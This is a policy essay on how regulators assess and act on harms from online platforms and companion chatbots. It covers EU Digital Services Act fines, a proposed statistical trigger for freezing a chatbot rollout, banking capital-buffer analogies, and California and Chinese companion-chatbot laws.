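*EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu for a poor risk assessment. An independent organisation bought and tested Temu products for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained dangerous chemicals or parts that could suffocate a child. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said Temu had played down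 real dangers in a vague and incomplete document that was "not grounded in solid evidence". Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and not its current systems.

A regulator could use the same approach on a chatbot developer. It could commission its own simulated conversations and a survey of users and non-users, then compare the results with the developer's claims.

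The table sets the Temu case beside three others, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Opened | Result | What the case rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency | December 2023 | €120 million fine on 5 December 2025, after about 24 months | Missing or defective procedures |
| Temu, risk assessment | 31 October 2024 | €200 million fine on 28 May 2026, after about 19 months | A poor assessment, contradicted by product tests |
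| TikTok, addictive design and video feed | More than two years before November 2026 | Preliminary findings on 6 February and 6 November 2026, no decision | Design features and their possible effects |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | No decision | Illegal images, and whether X assessed and reduced the risk |

The Commission fined X for misleading "verified" marks on accounts, an inadequate archive of advertisements and poor access to data for researchers. It did not have to show that these faults had harmed anyone. Access to data matters for finding diffuse harms, but even this decision has been slow to take effect. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*, the Commission accepted X's plan to repair the archive and open up its data, although the Board had judged the plan insufficient, and gave X six months to carry it out.

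DSA fines totalled €870 million by August 2026, as reported. The total includes the fines on X and Temu and a €550 million fine on the marketplace AliExpress, which Stan (2026) reported in July in *AliExpress fine*. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* shows that there had been no further fines by early December, although the Commission had reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases. Marketplaces selling illegal or unsafe goods account for €750 million of the total, and none of the fines were for harm to users' mental health.

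TikTok's case could change that, and it is the closest precedent for a chatbot that makes people dependent. In February the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that a constant supply of new videos can put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In November the Commission turned to the recommendation system, which shows more videos about sadness or body image to people who already watch them. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that the Commission thinks TikTok has not adequately assessed this risk and that TikTok's safeguards do not work.

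In the published summaries of these findings, the Commission describes what repeated exposure "may" do to users but doesn't estimate how many it has harmed. This approach is legally sensible because the DSA requires companies to assess foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. Otherwise, a company could avoid the law by never measuring harm. But without an estimate, nobody can say how much good a redesign would do. Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri* reports that the Commission suggested TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos. TikTok could test both the Commission's claim of harm and this remedy by making the change for a random half of its users and comparing their well-being with that of the rest.

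Enforcement is also slow. The Commission accepted Temu's plan for improvement in October 2026, almost two years after opening the case. It responds to complaints about delay by saying that its decisions have to survive in court. The plan is encouraging because Temu must use "reliable metrics" to find out whether its measures reduce the risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). The seven platforms' reports on elections lacked such metrics.

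Companies sometimes concede sooner. Albert mentions that TikTok launched a rewards programme in its TikTok Lite app without the required assessment, then withdrew it from the EU.

### A checklist for a chatbot's first assessment

Readers should first check what the assessment covers. If it discusses web search but leaves out ordinary conversation, memory or a companion mode, the rest is of little use for judging the risk of emotional dependence. The table then lists five things to look for, with invented answers for a chatbot that has 45 million users in the EU.

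| Look for | A useful answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "Before the update, 1.0% of users a year became dependent, by a published questionnaire" | "The risk is low" |
| Outcome measure | Dependence, or time spent with friends | The number of break reminders sent |
| Comparison | 200,000 random users kept on the old version and 200,000 given the new one | This year's users against last year's |
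| Size of effect | "A rise of 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.16" | "No significant difference", with no interval |
| Result that would change the product | "We will withdraw the update if the rise exceeds 0.05 points" | "We will continue to monitor the situation" |

From the useful answers, a reader can work out that the update causes roughly 17,000 to 73,000 extra cases a year, and that the company's own rule requires it to withdraw the update if it accepts the central estimate of 45,000. An auditor could confirm that the company assigned users at random, repeat the calculation from the raw data and ask a new sample of users the same questions.

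A company can't include a year-long comparison in its first assessment unless it started one a year earlier, so a first report would still be acceptable if it gives a baseline, describes a comparison already under way and says when the results are due. If the second report has no results either, the regulator should ask for the raw data.

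## Writing a trigger: what evidence should tighten a rule

Even a thorough risk assessment changes nothing if nobody has to act on it. Critics of monitoring can fairly object that evidence may accumulate for years while a harmful system stays in use. The FDA, for example, had the VIGOR trial results for 51 months before Merck withdrew Vioxx. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* found no sign of an incident response plan in 92.7% of the 480 AI incidents it studied, although news reports would often leave out such a plan even if it existed.

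Some proposed laws would repeat the problem. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six US bills in the year to March 2026 that aim to assess or address AI's effects on jobs. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) describes one bill that would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, and another that would order a study of the jobs AI creates, changes or eliminates. As she describes them, neither bill specifies a number of layoffs at which the government would have to act.

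### The seven parts of a trigger

A trigger meets this objection only if it leaves little room for argument about what has to happen. It needs seven parts:

1. The measure. "The share of users above a cut-off on a published dependence questionnaire" is a measure, but "user well-being" is too vague.
2. The level at which the duty begins, and the baseline for comparison.
3. The standard of proof, which is how sure the responsible body must be that the harm is real.
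4. The responsible body. If two agencies share the duty, each can wait for the other.
5. The required step, such as "stop giving the new version to more users". A duty to "consider measures" requires almost nothing.
6. The deadline, counted from a date that nobody can easily move, such as the last day of a survey.
7. The condition for lifting the restriction. Without one, a restriction can outlast the reason for it, and officials who expect this will hesitate to impose it.

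*The Watchtower Imperative* proposes judging a monitoring system by the share of risks that have an assigned test, a baseline and a threshold for escalation. Findings would go to the company, its regulator and national cybersecurity bodies, but the proposal doesn't specify what any of them would have to do in response.

### How sure a regulator should be

A regulator can make two mistakes. It can tighten a rule on a harmless system, at a cost of *C*, or fail to tighten it on a harmful one, at a cost of *H*. If *p* is the probability that the system is harmful, tightening has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and inaction has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Tightening is therefore the better choice when

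*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose the invented chatbot's new version has reached a random 1 million of its 10 million users, and the regulator has to decide whether to freeze the rollout there for a year. If the version is harmful, a freeze prevents 9,000 of the 10,000 extra cases. At an assumed €5,000 per case, *H* is €45 million. If the version is harmless, 9 million people wait a year for an improvement worth about 56 cents to each of them, so *C* is €5 million. The regulator should freeze the rollout if the probability of harm exceeds 5/(5 + 45), or 10%. (Users also lose the improvement if the version is harmful. Subtracting this loss from *H* raises the threshold to 11%.)

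The threshold depends heavily on the value assigned to a case. It is 36% at €1,000 per case and about 1% at €50,000. Statisticians can't settle that value, so the regulator should choose it publicly before the results arrive.

This 10% refers to the probability that the version is harmful, which depends on what the regulator knew beforehand as well as on the new data. It is not comparable to the 5% used in significance tests, which only limits how often harmless versions raise false alarms.

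Suppose that one in 20 past updates raised the yearly rate of harm from 1.0% to 1.1%, and the rest had no effect. A year-long study with 163,000 users of each version finds 110 more cases on the new version. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, in about 6% of studies, so the result is not statistically significant. But a difference of 110 cases is about four times as likely if the new version is harmful as if it is harmless. This raises the probability of harm from 5% to about 17%, so the regulator should freeze the rollout.

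A statistically significant difference can also be too weak a reason to tighten a rule. If only one update in 100 had been harmful, a difference of 125 cases would be significant, but the probability of harm would still be about 8%, so the regulator should let the rollout continue.

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which suits disputes where the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. A regulator using that standard would do nothing at a 40% probability of harm, even though the expected cost would be €18 million for inaction and only €3 million for a freeze. Because a company may challenge a freeze in court, the law should state the lower standard explicitly, so that judges review how the regulator estimated the probability rather than demand proof of harm.

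The rule can also justify a limit before any study begins. If one in five new companion products turned out to be harmful, a new product would have a 20% chance of being harmful at launch, already above the 10% threshold. If each case does five times as much damage to minors, the threshold for them falls to about 2%, and even an ordinary update with a 5% chance of harm should start under a limit.

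A stronger step needs stronger evidence. The regulator should compare each step with the next milder one rather than with doing nothing. If the version is harmful, withdrawing it from the remaining 1 million users would prevent another 1,000 cases, or €5 million of harm. If it is harmless, and withdrawing it costs €12 million more than freezing it, withdrawal is better only if the probability of harm exceeds 12/(12 + 5), or about 71%.

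### What sets off existing AI triggers

Existing rules mostly respond to how many people use a system, how capable it is, or whether a serious incident has occurred. The table sorts some examples.

| What sets off the duty | Examples | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | The EU's Digital Services Act, China's rules on human-like AI services | A risk or safety assessment |
| Serious incident | The EU AI Act, state laws in California and New York | A report within days |
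| Capability or computing power | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the EU AI Act's strictest rules for models | Safeguards or further duties |
| Measured outcome in the population | Proposed US legislation on unemployment | A higher tax or a government response |

China's rules come closest to addressing emotional dependence. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that simulate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), a provider must submit a safety assessment when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provider must also submit one before launch and when new technology significantly changes the service.

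These thresholds are far lower than the Digital Services Act's 45 million users, so they would cover many companion apps that are too small for the European duties. The assessment must include users' ages and how long they use the service, and provincial authorities review the reports every year. But reaching a threshold only requires the provider to assess the service, and there is no measured rate of dependence at which the provider must change anything.

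The Chinese rules contain a trigger for individual users. If someone shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that they are talking to an AI and display their usage time after every two consecutive hours. The provider must also restrict or suspend a service if it discovers "major safety risks" in it, but it may never discover any if it doesn't look for them. Fines reach only about $30,000, though the authorities can order a provider to stop offering the service. The rules exclude educational services and work assistants, so they offer no protection against the loss of skills.

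The EU AI Act usually requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days. California also allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours, according to Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. *The Watchtower Imperative* recommends adding up many mild reports, as epidemiologists do, to catch harms that build up without a reportable incident. But it would also escalate findings by severity instead of number, so many mild cases might not trigger a response. For emotional dependence, an authority would need to add up the reports.

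Triggers based on capability often leave the key judgement to the company. Kwon and Casper, who study AI systems that developers use internally, report that European rules require a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the provider decides what counts as "material". The California and New York laws have a similar gap, because neither defines "extensively", a word that determines which internal uses they cover.

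No AI law in force appears to tie a restriction to a measured harm across a population, such as a rise in dependence or a loss of skills. The nearest examples are proposals about jobs. The House of Representatives received the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 6 August and referred it to two committees. It would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell (the small units of text that models process) or on their AI revenue, whichever raised more. Osmonbekov gives the starting rates as 2% and 3% while unemployment is at or below 5%, with higher rates as unemployment rises. The money would pay for new jobs, so the programme could grow when more people needed work, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

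This bill has most of the seven parts. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, identifies the measure as the U-4 rate, which counts people who have given up looking for work as well as the unemployed. The tax rate would rise by formula, without a new vote. The trigger is quick because nobody would have to prove that AI had caused the unemployment, but it is crude because an ordinary recession would also raise the tax. That mistake may be tolerable for a tax that funds jobs, but it would be harder to accept for a chatbot ban triggered by a rise in loneliness, which might have nothing to do with the product.

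A second proposal has an even simpler trigger. According to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), Senator Brian Schatz was working on a bill that would set off an automatic government response if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters.

### The credit gap that guides bank capital

Banking regulators have more experience with this kind of trigger. A single loan rarely endangers anyone except the borrower and the bank, but too much lending by a country's banks may lead to a financial crisis. Since 2014, several European countries have used a *countercyclical capital buffer*, which is extra capital that banks must hold while lending grows too fast. Regulators can release the buffer in a crisis, which helps banks absorb losses and keep lending.

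The main indicator is the *credit-to-GDP gap*, which is the ratio of private credit to national income minus its long-term trend. Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* converts the gap into a recommended buffer:

- If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the buffer is 0%.
- If the gap is between 2 and 10 points, the buffer is 0.3125 × gap − 0.625.
- If the gap is above 10 points, the buffer is 2.5%, and the authority may set it higher.

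If credit is 130% of national income and the trend is 124%, the gap is 6 points and the formula recommends a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily, would need another €1.25 billion of capital. The German version keeps the previous recommendation when the economy has shrunk over the past year. This is sensible because a fall in national income raises the ratio even if nobody is borrowing more.

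The formula is advisory. ESRB (2014), the European board that oversees risks to the financial system, wrote that the guide should not set the buffer automatically or bind the authority, partly because it works better in some countries than in others. ECB (2019) calls this approach "guided discretion", in which authorities start from the indicator, then consider other data and apply their own judgement.

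The authorities have used that discretion freely. Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, studied buffer decisions across Europe and found that authorities followed neither the formula nor the other variables that the ESRB had recommended. According to the ECB, only France and Slovakia had gaps above 2 points among the euro area countries that announced increases in 2018. Other countries used their discretion to raise buffers when the formula recommended zero.

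They had good reasons to distrust the formula. Funcas (2026) puts Spain's gap in 2025 at −26.8 points after a long decline in credit. The ratio would have to rise by almost 29 points relative to its trend before the formula gave a buffer above zero. Yet Banco de España's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), using a wider set of indicators, put the risk at an intermediate level. In Slovakia, the formula gave a buffer of zero in March 2026, but NBS, the central bank, said its data did not go back far enough for the gap to be meaningful.

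Drehmann and Tsatsaronis defend the gap in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, although they accept that many criticisms of it have merit. They argue that some critics misunderstand the purpose of the buffer and the role of the indicator. This is a reasonable defence of using the gap as a guide, but it implies that the formula is not reliable enough to be the sole basis for the decision.

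A regulator of chatbots would face both of these data problems. A new survey of dependence would have a short history, and a baseline that followed recent trends would treat a steady rise as normal. Comparing users of the new version with a random group on the old one avoids both problems because the comparison doesn't depend on past trends. The banking system's regular decisions are also worth copying, because they make it harder for an authority to forget the evidence, even when no result forces it to act. BIS's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* covers how often authorities decide on the buffer, how they communicate the decision, and what happens to surplus capital when the buffer returns to zero.

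### A trigger for the invented chatbot

The table gives a full trigger for the new version, which a random 1 million of the 10 million users already have. The trigger is based on the costs from the earlier calculation and an assumed 5% prior probability of harm.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | The difference in the yearly rate of dependence, by a published questionnaire, between 163,000 users of the new version and 163,000 of the old, all chosen at random |
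| Level | A rise of 0.06 percentage points for a freeze and 0.10 for withdrawal |
| Standard of proof | A probability of harm above 10% for a freeze and 71% for withdrawal, by a method published before release |
| Responsible body | The national regulator, acting on figures from an independent research institute |
| Required step | Freeze the rollout at 1 million users, or return all of them to the old version |
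| Deadline | The institute reports within 30 days of the last survey, and the regulator acts within another 30 |
| Lifting | The freeze ends when further data, or a study of a corrected version, brings the probability of harm below 5% |

The standards of proof determine the levels. With groups of this size, the probability of harm is just above 10% after an observed rise of 0.06 points, or 98 extra cases, and about 73% after a rise of 0.10 points, or 163 extra cases.

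If the version really raises the rate to 1.1%, the trigger leads to withdrawal in about 50% of studies and a freeze in another 37%. It misses the harm in the remaining 13%. If the version is harmless, the trigger wrongly freezes it about 5% of the time and almost never withdraws it. The process takes 14 months, during which a harmful version causes about 1,170 extra cases among its 1 million users. Releasing it to everyone at once would have caused about 11,700.

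The probability for lifting the freeze is lower than the one for imposing it. If both were 10%, a few more or fewer cases could repeatedly start and stop the rollout, which would be expensive for the developer and confusing for users.

This trigger is based on only two possibilities, no effect and a rise of 0.1 points. A real one should allow for larger and smaller effects and add sequential tests to stop a very harmful version within weeks. The starting probability also needs regular revision. If it were 10% instead of 5%, the threshold for a freeze would fall from 0.06 to 0.05 points.

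### Gaming the trigger

A developer who knows the trigger level has a reason to stay just below it. The developer may do this by reducing harm, which is the purpose of the rule, but might instead make the survey hard for the product's heaviest users to find. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats this kind of circumvention as a risk in its own right and advises regulators to plan for it.

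Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Banks and capital requirements*, used European data from 2017 to 2024 to study how banks responded when countries raised their capital buffers. The banks bought more credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, on loans to firms in those countries. This need not be evasion, because the insurance transfers some risk to the seller. But a regulator who watched only whether banks raised capital or cut loans would have missed it.

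The chatbot's developer could most obviously avoid the trigger by producing no result, so the rule should impose the freeze automatically if the developer fails to supply the data on time. The developer could also retire the version a month before the study ended and release a nearly identical one, so the result should apply to the successor unless tests show that the harmful behaviour has gone. The institute should send the questionnaires itself and choose whom to ask. *The Watchtower Imperative* also calls for evaluators who do not depend financially on the companies they assess.

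A company can avoid a trigger based on user numbers by dividing one app into several smaller ones. The Chinese rules partly prevent this by also requiring an assessment before launch, regardless of the number of users.

### Living with false alarms

Suppose the regulator applies this trigger to 100 new versions, five of which are harmful. It will freeze about four of the five harmful versions and about four of the 95 harmless ones, so about half of its freezes will be mistakes. Under the assumed costs, the trigger is still well worth using, because the mistaken freezes cost about €22 million and the correct ones prevent about €196 million of harm.

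The public may not think this tradeoff is worthwhile, because people can see a harmless product being delayed but can't see the harm that a correct freeze prevented. After a few mistakes, companies will press for a higher trigger level, and politicians may agree. The regulator can prepare for this by publishing the expected number of false alarms in advance and ending each mistaken freeze promptly. It should also limit the number of outcomes that can trigger a freeze, since each adds another chance of a false alarm.

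### Automatic or discretionary action

An automatic trigger is fast and hard to lobby against, because the decision is made before anyone knows which company will lose. But any mistake in its design also takes effect automatically. In Spain, an automatic buffer based on the credit gap would have stayed at zero whatever the central bank saw in its other indicators. A discretionary trigger avoids such errors but allows the delay that triggers are meant to prevent.

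Whether a step should be automatic depends on how disruptive it is. A freeze causes little disruption and is reversible, so it can be automatic. Withdrawal is more disruptive and may harm users who rely on the product, so an official should confirm it, but the official's inaction should not block it. The withdrawal could take effect on the thirtieth day unless the regulator published reasons for refusing, and the refusal could expire after 90 days. The regulator would then have to keep justifying its refusal to act, rather than having to justify the withdrawal.

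The proposed US tax has a similar structure. Its rates would rise automatically, but PolicyRisk reports that the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. An emergency exception is narrow enough to keep the rule binding, whereas a power to refuse whenever action seemed "disproportionate" would make it advisory.

An override must also let a regulator act before any level is reached if the regulator learns of a serious harm that the questionnaire does not cover. Otherwise a developer could treat a result of 0.059 points as a guarantee that nobody will intervene.

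Someone must also be able to enforce the duty against the regulator. A law could let users' organisations ask a court to order a freeze once the deadline has passed. The judge would only have to check the institute's figure and the date, which is much easier than deciding whether a chatbot has made thousands of people dependent.

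## How rules on deployed AI have been changed

Courts have already held an air pollution regulator to deadlines of this kind. In 1977 the US Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reconsider its limits on common air pollutants every five years. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) reports that the agency fell behind schedule and began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. It still completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others.

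The reviews also changed what the EPA measured. Its early limits on particles targeted visible black smoke. When studies linked illness more strongly to smaller particles, the agency switched to those under 10 micrometres, and later to those under 2.5. Congress had paid for ten years of research to inform these reviews, and outside scientists checked the EPA's summary of the evidence before officials made decisions. A limit on hours spent with a chatbot might need a similar correction if hours turn out to be the wrong measure.

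Few programmes work this well. McCray and colleagues examined 32 US initiatives to revise old rules and found only five that both committed an agency to reconsider a rule and gathered new evidence to inform that decision. Six others were promises of regular reviews, but the researchers could not confirm that any had been kept. Some agencies changed rules without learning anything new. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used a study to adjust a rule. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021) notes that every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, yet progress has been slow.

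### When a rule should be adjustable

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, which George Washington University published in September 2026, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies because regulators know little at first and the technology keeps changing. Both reasons apply to chatbots. For extreme risks, the article instead advises regulators to specify the worst outcomes first and plan for them with scenarios, before any have occurred. Unlike an engineered pathogen, emotional dependence mostly falls outside this category.

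Bennear and Wiener propose a narrower test in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*. They first ask whether the balance between a rule's benefits and costs is likely to change considerably. If it isn't, a fixed rule is enough. A fixed rule is probably enough for a duty to tell users they are talking to a machine, because the duty costs little and will not go out of date soon.

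If the balance is likely to change, they ask whether there are enough data to set thresholds now. If there are, a regulator can write a rule that adjusts itself, which they call *intrinsic* adaptation. Their example is the carbon market of several north-eastern US states, which releases extra emission permits when the price rises too high. If there aren't, officials have to revisit the rule later, which is *planned* adaptation and also depends on the politics of changing the rule. Intrinsic adaptation is faster, but it can change only what the rule's designers foresaw. An automatic freeze on a chatbot's rollout is intrinsic, but replacing a questionnaire that measures users' dependence poorly would take a planned review.

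### Five legal means

Governments can adjust a rule, or its effect on one product, in five main ways.

| Means | Example | Speed | Safeguard against abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | US air-quality limits, every five years | Years, and often late | Outside scientists check the evidence, and courts can enforce the date |
| Delegated act, by which legislators let officials amend part of a law | The European Commission adds a use to the EU AI Act's high-risk list | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it | The European Parliament or the Council can block the act or take back the power |
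| Expiry date | California's ban on toys with companion chatbots, until 1 January 2031 | Automatic | Legislators have to vote again to keep the rule |
| Provisional measure | An interim order under the Digital Services Act | Days or weeks | The Commission must show urgency and initial evidence of a breach, and the order has an end date |
| Order to change or withdraw a product | An order under the EU AI Act against a system that presents a risk | At most 15 working days for the company to comply | Other member states and the Commission can object, and the company can go to court |

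Legislators usually limit delegated acts tightly, although such acts seem well suited to a technology that changes quickly. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list by delegated act, but only within the eight areas that the law already names. It might add a chatbot that tutors pupils, because education is one of the areas, but it could not add a general companion chatbot. Extending the list of banned practices requires an amendment by the Parliament and the Council.

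An expiry date protects companies from an outdated restriction but does not produce evidence. Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* (2026) describes the toy ban, which covers products for children under 16. While the ban lasts, few Californian children will use such toys, so legislators deciding whether to renew it will have to rely on evidence from elsewhere about the toys' effects.

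Regulators can impose provisional measures quickly, and the threat of one may be enough to make a company act. In April 2024 the European Commission announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme in TikTok Lite, and TikTok suspended it two days later. The final decision can take far longer. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It did not fine the company until 2025. A provisional order should therefore lapse unless the authority presents new evidence by a fixed date.

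### California's two laws on companion chatbots

California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025 and rewrote much of it in 2026. The original law, Senate Bill 243, followed the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot. *Companion chatbots* (2025), a July analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, relies mainly on his case and similar ones in Texas and Belgium. It also cites two findings about loneliness, though neither shows that chatbots cause it. About 12% of people who used companion chatbots did so because of loneliness, and in a separate survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, the few who treated it as a companion were lonelier than the rest.

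California's Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and to refer users at risk to crisis services. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

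The July version had been stricter. It required independent audits, prohibited rewards at unpredictable intervals and applied the three-hour reminders to all users. It also required operators to report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject. A coalition including the trade group TechNet had objected to the cost of audits and reports and to reminders for users of general chatbots. The timing does not prove that lobbying removed these provisions. The coalition had also opposed private lawsuits, but they stayed in the law.

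From July 2027, chatbot operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but this count will be a poor guide to safety. Suppose two chatbots each have 5,000 users in crisis. One detects 90% of them and issues 4,500 referrals, while the other detects half and issues 2,500. The second will look safer because it issued fewer referrals, even though it missed 2,000 more people. Readers also cannot adjust for the number of users, because the report "shall include only" the listed information, which leaves that number out.

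Legislators acted before these reports came in. Within days of the law taking effect in January 2026, its sponsor had a bill to strengthen it, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much broader bill, Senate Bill 1119. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

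The new law replaces the 2025 rules for minors. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) describes its main duties. Operators must determine users' ages by specified methods or treat everyone as a child. Unless a parent changes the settings, children may use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations are turned off. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must also assess the risks to them and document how it will reduce those risks. As under the Digital Services Act, the operator does the assessment itself, and no score on it prevents the launch.

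Assessments before release start on 1 July 2027, according to CalMatters, and annual assessments and independent audits start on 1 January 2029, according to Mondaq. California has restored the audits it had dropped, but they will begin more than three years after the first law passed.

### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted sooner than California's legislators, but only to gather information. On 11 September 2025, about two weeks after Raine's parents sued OpenAI, it ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots and how they test and monitor the chatbots for harm to children, before and after release. The answers could fill some gaps in the public evidence, but such studies are slow. The FTC's earlier study of social media and video services took almost four years, from its orders in December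 2020 to its report in September 2024.

China published a draft of its rules on human-like AI services in late December 2025, and the final version took effect on 15 July 2026. It could move quickly because a government agency wrote the rules and no elected legislature had to approve them. Companies and the public could comment on the draft, but that is a weaker safeguard than legislative approval.

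In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. After the scandal over Grok's sexualised images around the new year, the Parliament and the Council added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. This would probably have taken much longer if the Omnibus had not already been under negotiation.

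The table compares the five steps. For China it counts from the draft, since no single event clearly prompted the rules.

| Step | What came first | Time until it applied | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 law | Setzer's death in February 2024 and similar cases | 22 months | A suicide protocol for all users, break reminders for minors |
| California, 2026 law | Raine's death in April 2025 | 27 months | Age checks, time limits and risk assessments for children's use |
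| FTC inquiry | Lawsuits and press reports | Weeks | Information from seven companies, with no change to any chatbot |
| China, 2026 rules | Draft of December 2025 | Under 7 months | Safety assessments, warnings to dependent users |
| EU image ban | The Grok images | About 11 months | No AI systems that make these images |

### Why single deaths counted for more than statistics

In California, deaths clearly mattered more than population data. In 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the full effects of people turning to AI in place of human connection "are unknown", and cited high-profile incidents in which users had harmed or killed themselves. Most accounts of the two laws name two teenagers, but the legislators had no estimate of how many Californians had become dependent on a chatbot. The European ban had more numerical evidence behind it because researchers had counted the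 images, though a single image would have shown what Grok could do.

This was reasonable for some of the rules. One transcript can show that a chatbot discussed methods of suicide with a child, and referring someone to a crisis line takes little effort, so waiting for a survey would have been a mistake. Individual cases are much less useful for deciding how long a child may safely talk to a chatbot. California chose a reminder every three hours in 2025 and a limit of one hour at a time in 2026, while China chose a reminder after two hours. If anyone had measured the effect of session length, these times would probably be closer together.

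California could still learn how the time limit affects young users. The law sets a maximum of an hour, so a developer could presumably limit a random half of its young users to 30 minutes and compare the two groups' sleep, schoolwork and time with friends after a year. Without such a trial, legislators who review the limit will have little evidence beyond publicized cases of harm.

Relying on deaths to prompt rules also determines which harms are regulated. All these measures address sudden injury, sexual images or emotional dependence, and the strictest protect children. None deals with adults who lose professional skills or gradually change their opinions, because those harms have no identifiable victim whose parents can speak to the press. For the same reason, the invented chatbot's 10,000 extra cases a year might never prompt a law unless at least one ended in a death that reporters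 could trace to the product.

California rewrote its rules for minors almost ten months before the first reports under the old law were due. McCray and colleagues would call this changing without learning. The new law may well be better, but nothing collected under the old one could show that.

### Rules that loosen

Adjustable rules can also become weaker. The same Omnibus that banned intimate images postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It delayed duties for systems in areas such as education and employment by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before the first of the old deadlines.

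The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. That is a fair reason to postpone enforcement, but it is not evidence that high-risk systems had become safer. The EPA, by contrast, based its relaxed limits on scientific reviews. A legislature can treat these cases differently by requiring the same kind of evidence to loosen a rule as to tighten it, and by allowing only one fixed-length delay for administrative reasons.

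Postponing a rule leaves people without its protection for longer. If an essay-grading system wrongly fails 1% of 300,000 pupils a year, and the postponed duties would have halved that rate, a 16-month delay means that 2,000 more pupils are wrongly failed.

### Lobbying, uncertainty and staff

Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that US agencies postpone rules on new technologies because they need a great deal of information before they can regulate. By the time they have the evidence, he argues, the industry is large enough to defeat the rules. His examples include electronic cigarettes and self-driving cars. California's laws fit the first half of this argument, since the legislature, which doesn't need such evidence to act, passed them while the FTC was still collecting it.

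They fit the second half less well. The AI industry was already powerful, yet the state Senate passed the 2026 bill by 39 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Companies mostly tried to shape the bill. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Chamber also said it preferred a bill to the ballot initiatives that others had proposed. OpenAI publicly supported the final law. A large company may support a rule because it thinks the rule is right, faces lawsuits, or expects smaller rivals to find compliance harder.

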